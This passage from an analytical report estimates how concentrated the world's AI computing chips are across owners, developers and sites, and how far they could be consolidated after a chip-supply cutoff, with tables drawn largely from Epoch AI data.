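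The attempts will be slightly out of date by the time the training cluster uses them. Developers can tolerate some delay, but attempts from a much older version of the model are less useful and can make training unstable. Sites with slow connections would therefore best suit tasks where each attempt takes a long time, such as writing and testing software, because each new copy of the model would produce hours of work. Pretraining would still need the large sites.

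## Who could combine the chips, and how far

If every AI chip running in early December 2026 were at one site, that site would have about 25 times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest today. Nobody could build it now. Five companies own most of the chips, but their customers and products already use much of that capacity. If a leading developer had gathered only the chips it was using at the end of 2025, the combined site would have been two to eight times as large as its biggest one.

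### Owners, users and sites

Ownership of AI chips is far more concentrated than their location, and use falls somewhere in between.

| Group | Share of world capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Five largest owners | 71% of chips sold |
| Five leading AI developers | 38% of chips running |
| Five largest sites | 10% of chips running |

Epoch AI finds that the five largest owners, the hyperscalers, increased their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. Google had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

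The five owners' share may have stopped rising. Nvidia said other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI also notes that Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, which had previously rented nearly all the chips it used.

The five largest sites at the end of 2025 were New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta, the two Colossus sites and Stargate Abilene. Together they had about 1.65 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 data.

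The estimates of use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the 2024 estimates come from its documentation. They cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | December 2024 (million H100e) | December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
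| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 1.46 | 6.13 | |

The total is 38% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, or about half if only 12 million were running. The total grew 4.2-fold in a year when the world's stock roughly tripled.

Newer evidence covers only some of the five. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. If the added chips are mostly Blackwells, that capacity would give each company 5 to 6.5 million H100e, or around 15% of the running stock.

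Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure, at least for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter. If it paid $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, that money would rent 1.8 to 3 million H100e for those three months.

SpaceXAI owns more chips than a year ago but has rented many of them out. In October 2026, Google began leasing 110,000 of its GPUs, probably Blackwells, which are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. If they are all at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI has at most 1.2 million H100e left there, before subtracting what Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI rent. No comparable new estimates exist for Google DeepMind or Meta's lab.

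Use of AI chips will probably become more concentrated. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, according to the Chinese financial news item *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* from 华尔街见闻. Patel expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027.

### Why owners can't simply redirect their chips

Google is the clearest example of a company that owns chips it isn't free to use. Epoch AI estimates that Google was running 3.42 million H100e of its own chips at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. On Epoch AI's central assumptions, outside cloud customers used about 1.1 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, and other Google products, such as search and advertising, 0.7 million. The split involves a lot of guesswork, and DeepMind's share could be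 anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

SemiAnalysis describes five years as a typical term for cloud customers' contracts. Because the stock has grown so fast, most of these contracts must be recent. Suppose every chip was rented out on a five-year contract when new, and the stock grew 2.5-fold a year. Chips more than four years old would then make up 1 ÷ 2.5⁴, or 2.6%, of the total. Less than 3% of the rented capacity would therefore become free in the first year after a cutoff, and about 6% within two years.

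At Meta, the main competing use for the chips is recommender systems, which support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year. In mid-2025, analysts thought these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI's central estimate is that recommender systems and other core products had about 0.8 million H100e, nearly as much as Meta's AI lab. Meta could give those chips to the lab, but it would risk the advertising income that pays for them.

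AI developers also need many of their chips to run their own services. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference, serving around a billion people. The other half wasn't all available for a single training run either. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Several companies can also have a claim on the same chip. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and some owners have borrowed against theirs. A lender might object if the owner wanted to move the chips to another state.

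### The consolidation ceiling

The consolidation ceiling is how many times larger the biggest site would be if it held all the chips in question:

ceiling = running stock ÷ capacity of the largest site

The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months, so a ceiling can also be expressed as months of past growth:

months = 7 × log₂(ceiling)

A ceiling of 8, for example, corresponds to three doublings, or 21 months. The table applies both formulas, as of the end of 2025, to the world, three owners, and four developers that rent chips or get them from a parent company.

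| Whose chips | Stock (million H100e) | Largest site (H100e) | Ceiling | Months of past growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 34 | 36 |
| Google | 3.42 | New Albany, 210,000 | 16 | 28 |
| Meta | 1.72 | Temple, 170,000 | 10 | 23 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | Either Colossus site, 280,000 | 2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | 5 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | New Albany, 210,000 | 8 | 20 |
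| Anthropic | 1.19 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Temple, 170,000 | 6 | 18 |

OpenAI's ceiling is probably too low, because it shares Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft.

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain. If Google's chips started running one quarter after their sale, as the world figure assumes, about 4 million H100e were running and Google's ceiling was 19. Epoch AI's model allows for longer delays, which lowers the ceiling to 16. The size of the New Albany campus matters more. If it needs the same 56% upward correction that Epoch AI later made to ten Google campuses as a group, that would lower the ceiling further, to about 10.

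Meta's ceiling depends on the exact date because its Prometheus site grew from 92,000 H100e in mid-October 2025 to 410,000 by 18 January 2026. If those chips were already running on 31 December 2025, Meta's ceiling was 4 rather than 10.

With Colossus 2 as the largest site, the world's ceiling has since fallen to 25, equivalent to 33 months of growth at the past rate. SpaceXAI's ceiling has fallen to 1.2 because Colossus 2 has outgrown everything else the company owns.

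The figures in months measure how much past growth a full consolidation would equal, but they don't predict how long it would take or whether anyone could do it. Past growth came from installing new chips in new buildings, whereas to consolidate after a cutoff, owners would have to remove working chips from existing ones. A single training run might also use only half to three-quarters of the resulting site.

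### After a supply cutoff

There seems to be little published research on how a halt in Taiwan's chip production would affect AI computing. The Baker Institute (2024) expects a far worse shortage of chips in general than the one during the pandemic, but does not single out AI chips. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an informal forum post, considers the loss of Taiwan in March or November 2026, against a baseline of 2.25-fold yearly growth in the world's computing power. Both dates have passed without such a loss.

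A cutoff of new chips would quickly limit the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the running stock at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two start at 20%, quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples, and reach 80% after almost five years. If the stock stopped growing, they would reach 100% in 14 to 16 months at the same growth rate.

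#### Chips in transit

Chips that have been sold but are not yet running would be the easiest to redirect, because their owners could send them to a large site without interrupting any service. In September 2026 these chips came to 8 to 14 million H100e, at least five times the capacity of Colossus 2. But they belong to many buyers, who have usually arranged power for them somewhere else.

#### Attrition

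If 37 million H100e are running at the cutoff and another 8 million arrive soon after, 39 million would still work after two years at the low failure rate estimated earlier, and 23 million at the high rate. Keeping Colossus 2 at its present size for those two years would take 0.2 to 1 million H100e of replacement chips, which would have to come from other sites.

#### Lost inference

The chips most useful to a large training site are also the most valuable for inference. Li's growth figures imply that the chips added in one year made up 62% of computing capacity but 78% of agentic inference capacity. An owner that moved its newest chips into training would therefore lose a larger share of its capacity to serve users than the H100e figures suggest.

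#### Power at the receiving site

Power would probably limit consolidation more than the number of chips would. The sites in Epoch AI's database have about 1,080 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At that ratio, the world's 37 million H100e would need about 34 gigawatts, 27 times what Colossus 2 has. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, so a 27-fold increase would take about 48 months at that rate, not 33.

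Smaller moves also need a lot of power, especially with older chips. Doubling Colossus 2 would take about 1.3 gigawatts with Nvidia B300s and 2.1 gigawatts with H100s. The site has about 1.25 gigawatts now.

An owner could get around part of this limit by swapping chips between sites. Amazon's New Carlisle site appears to hold mostly Trainium2s. Replacing its chips with B300s that use the same total power would provide about 1.18 million H100e, 44% more than it has now. Amazon would need about 470,000 B300s and would have to replace most of the cooling and networking, but it could move the Trainium2s into the buildings the B300s came from.

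### Leasing, buying and state direction

Leasing is the fastest way to give one developer more chips, because the chips stay where they are. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is the largest example so far. A lease doesn't make a site bigger, so it allows a larger training run only if one network already connects the chips or the developer can train across several sites.

Leasing has already become expensive. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month to lease 110,000 GPUs. If they are Blackwells, that is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 in a survey of contracts from August 2025. The deal may include other services, so the comparison is rough. After a cutoff, prices would probably rise further, and companies with old contracts could make money by giving up their chips. That might free many more chips than the 3% a year that expiring contracts would free.

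A developer that bought the chips could move them. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* uses a price of $43,000 for a B300. At that price, enough B300s to double Colossus 2 would have cost about $25 billion before a cutoff. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers, but that conclusion applies while factories keep making chips. After a cutoff, the five largest owners would have little reason to sell.

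Smaller owners are more likely to sell. The cloud companies, businesses and public bodies in Epoch AI's "Other" category have about a sixth of the world's capacity, or roughly 6 million H100e, which is four times as much as Colossus 2. But a buyer would have to negotiate with hundreds of them and then collect the chips from many countries, some of which might ban exports.

A government could override the contracts and order owners to cooperate. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, which would be 27 million H100e, or 18 times the capacity of Colossus 2. The government would still need somewhere to put the chips and would have to decide which services to switch off.

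#### The AI 2027 forecast for China

The best-known forecast of a government directing its country's chips is about China. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the computing power behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans by the end of 2027. Dean expected China to keep a roughly constant share of the world's AI computing power, about 12% or 13%, and to unify it into a single national effort. By the end of 2027, 90% of it would go to developing AGI, or human-level AI. Dean expected a world stock of 100 million H100e, so China's project would have about 12 million.

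Dean assumed that export controls would remain poorly enforced, smuggling would continue and Chinese chips would be about three years behind Nvidia's. Dean's starting figure for the share of Chinese computing already going to AGI is less clear, because it is 20% in one place and 40% in another.

Dean's forecasts of chip quantities have been close so far. Dean expected 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 20 million. China has an estimated 3.7 million H100e, and Chinese companies rent about a million more abroad. Together these make up 13% of the running stock, though both numbers are rough.

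The known sites show little sign of the centralisation Dean forecast, though his forecast has another year to run. The three largest hold only about 8% of China's chips, and Huawei and DeepSeek have separate plans to expand. A government could still direct computing power at many sites toward one project without moving any chips, which would be hard to see in satellite images.

China would gain a lot if it put all its chips in one place. It has 3.7 million H100e in total but only 123,000 at its largest known site, so its ceiling is about 30, higher than the world's. The combined site would be 2.5 times as large as Colossus 2. But if the chips were only as efficient as those at Huawei's Horinger campus, the site would need 7.7 gigawatts, about six times as much power as Colossus 2.

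### Is the dispersed stock a useful reserve?

One view is that further consolidation would add little. A few companies already control most of the chips, and the developers whose chips are most concentrated have few left to combine. SpaceXAI could make its largest site only 1.2 times as big by adding everything else it owns. For Anthropic, the maximum was 2.5 times at the end of 2025, and much of its capacity serves customers. Developers also seldom use a whole cluster for a single training run, so after a cutoff they could train larger models for a while without moving any chips.

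The opposite view is based on the 96% of running capacity outside Colossus 2. Adding a tenth of that capacity to the site would make it 3.4 times as large, an increase equal to about a year of past growth. A government might find that much among uninstalled chips alone.

The second view is right about the number of chips, but the first is closer to what a company could do on its own. A two- to fivefold increase over today's largest site looks plausible for a determined government or an owner as large as Google. Finding the power could easily take one to two years. At the past rate, the record for IT power rose two- to fivefold in 10 to 23 months, and companies then had a strong reason to build because new chips were arriving. An owner that linked several sites by fibre would avoid most of that wait, because each site already has power for its own chips.
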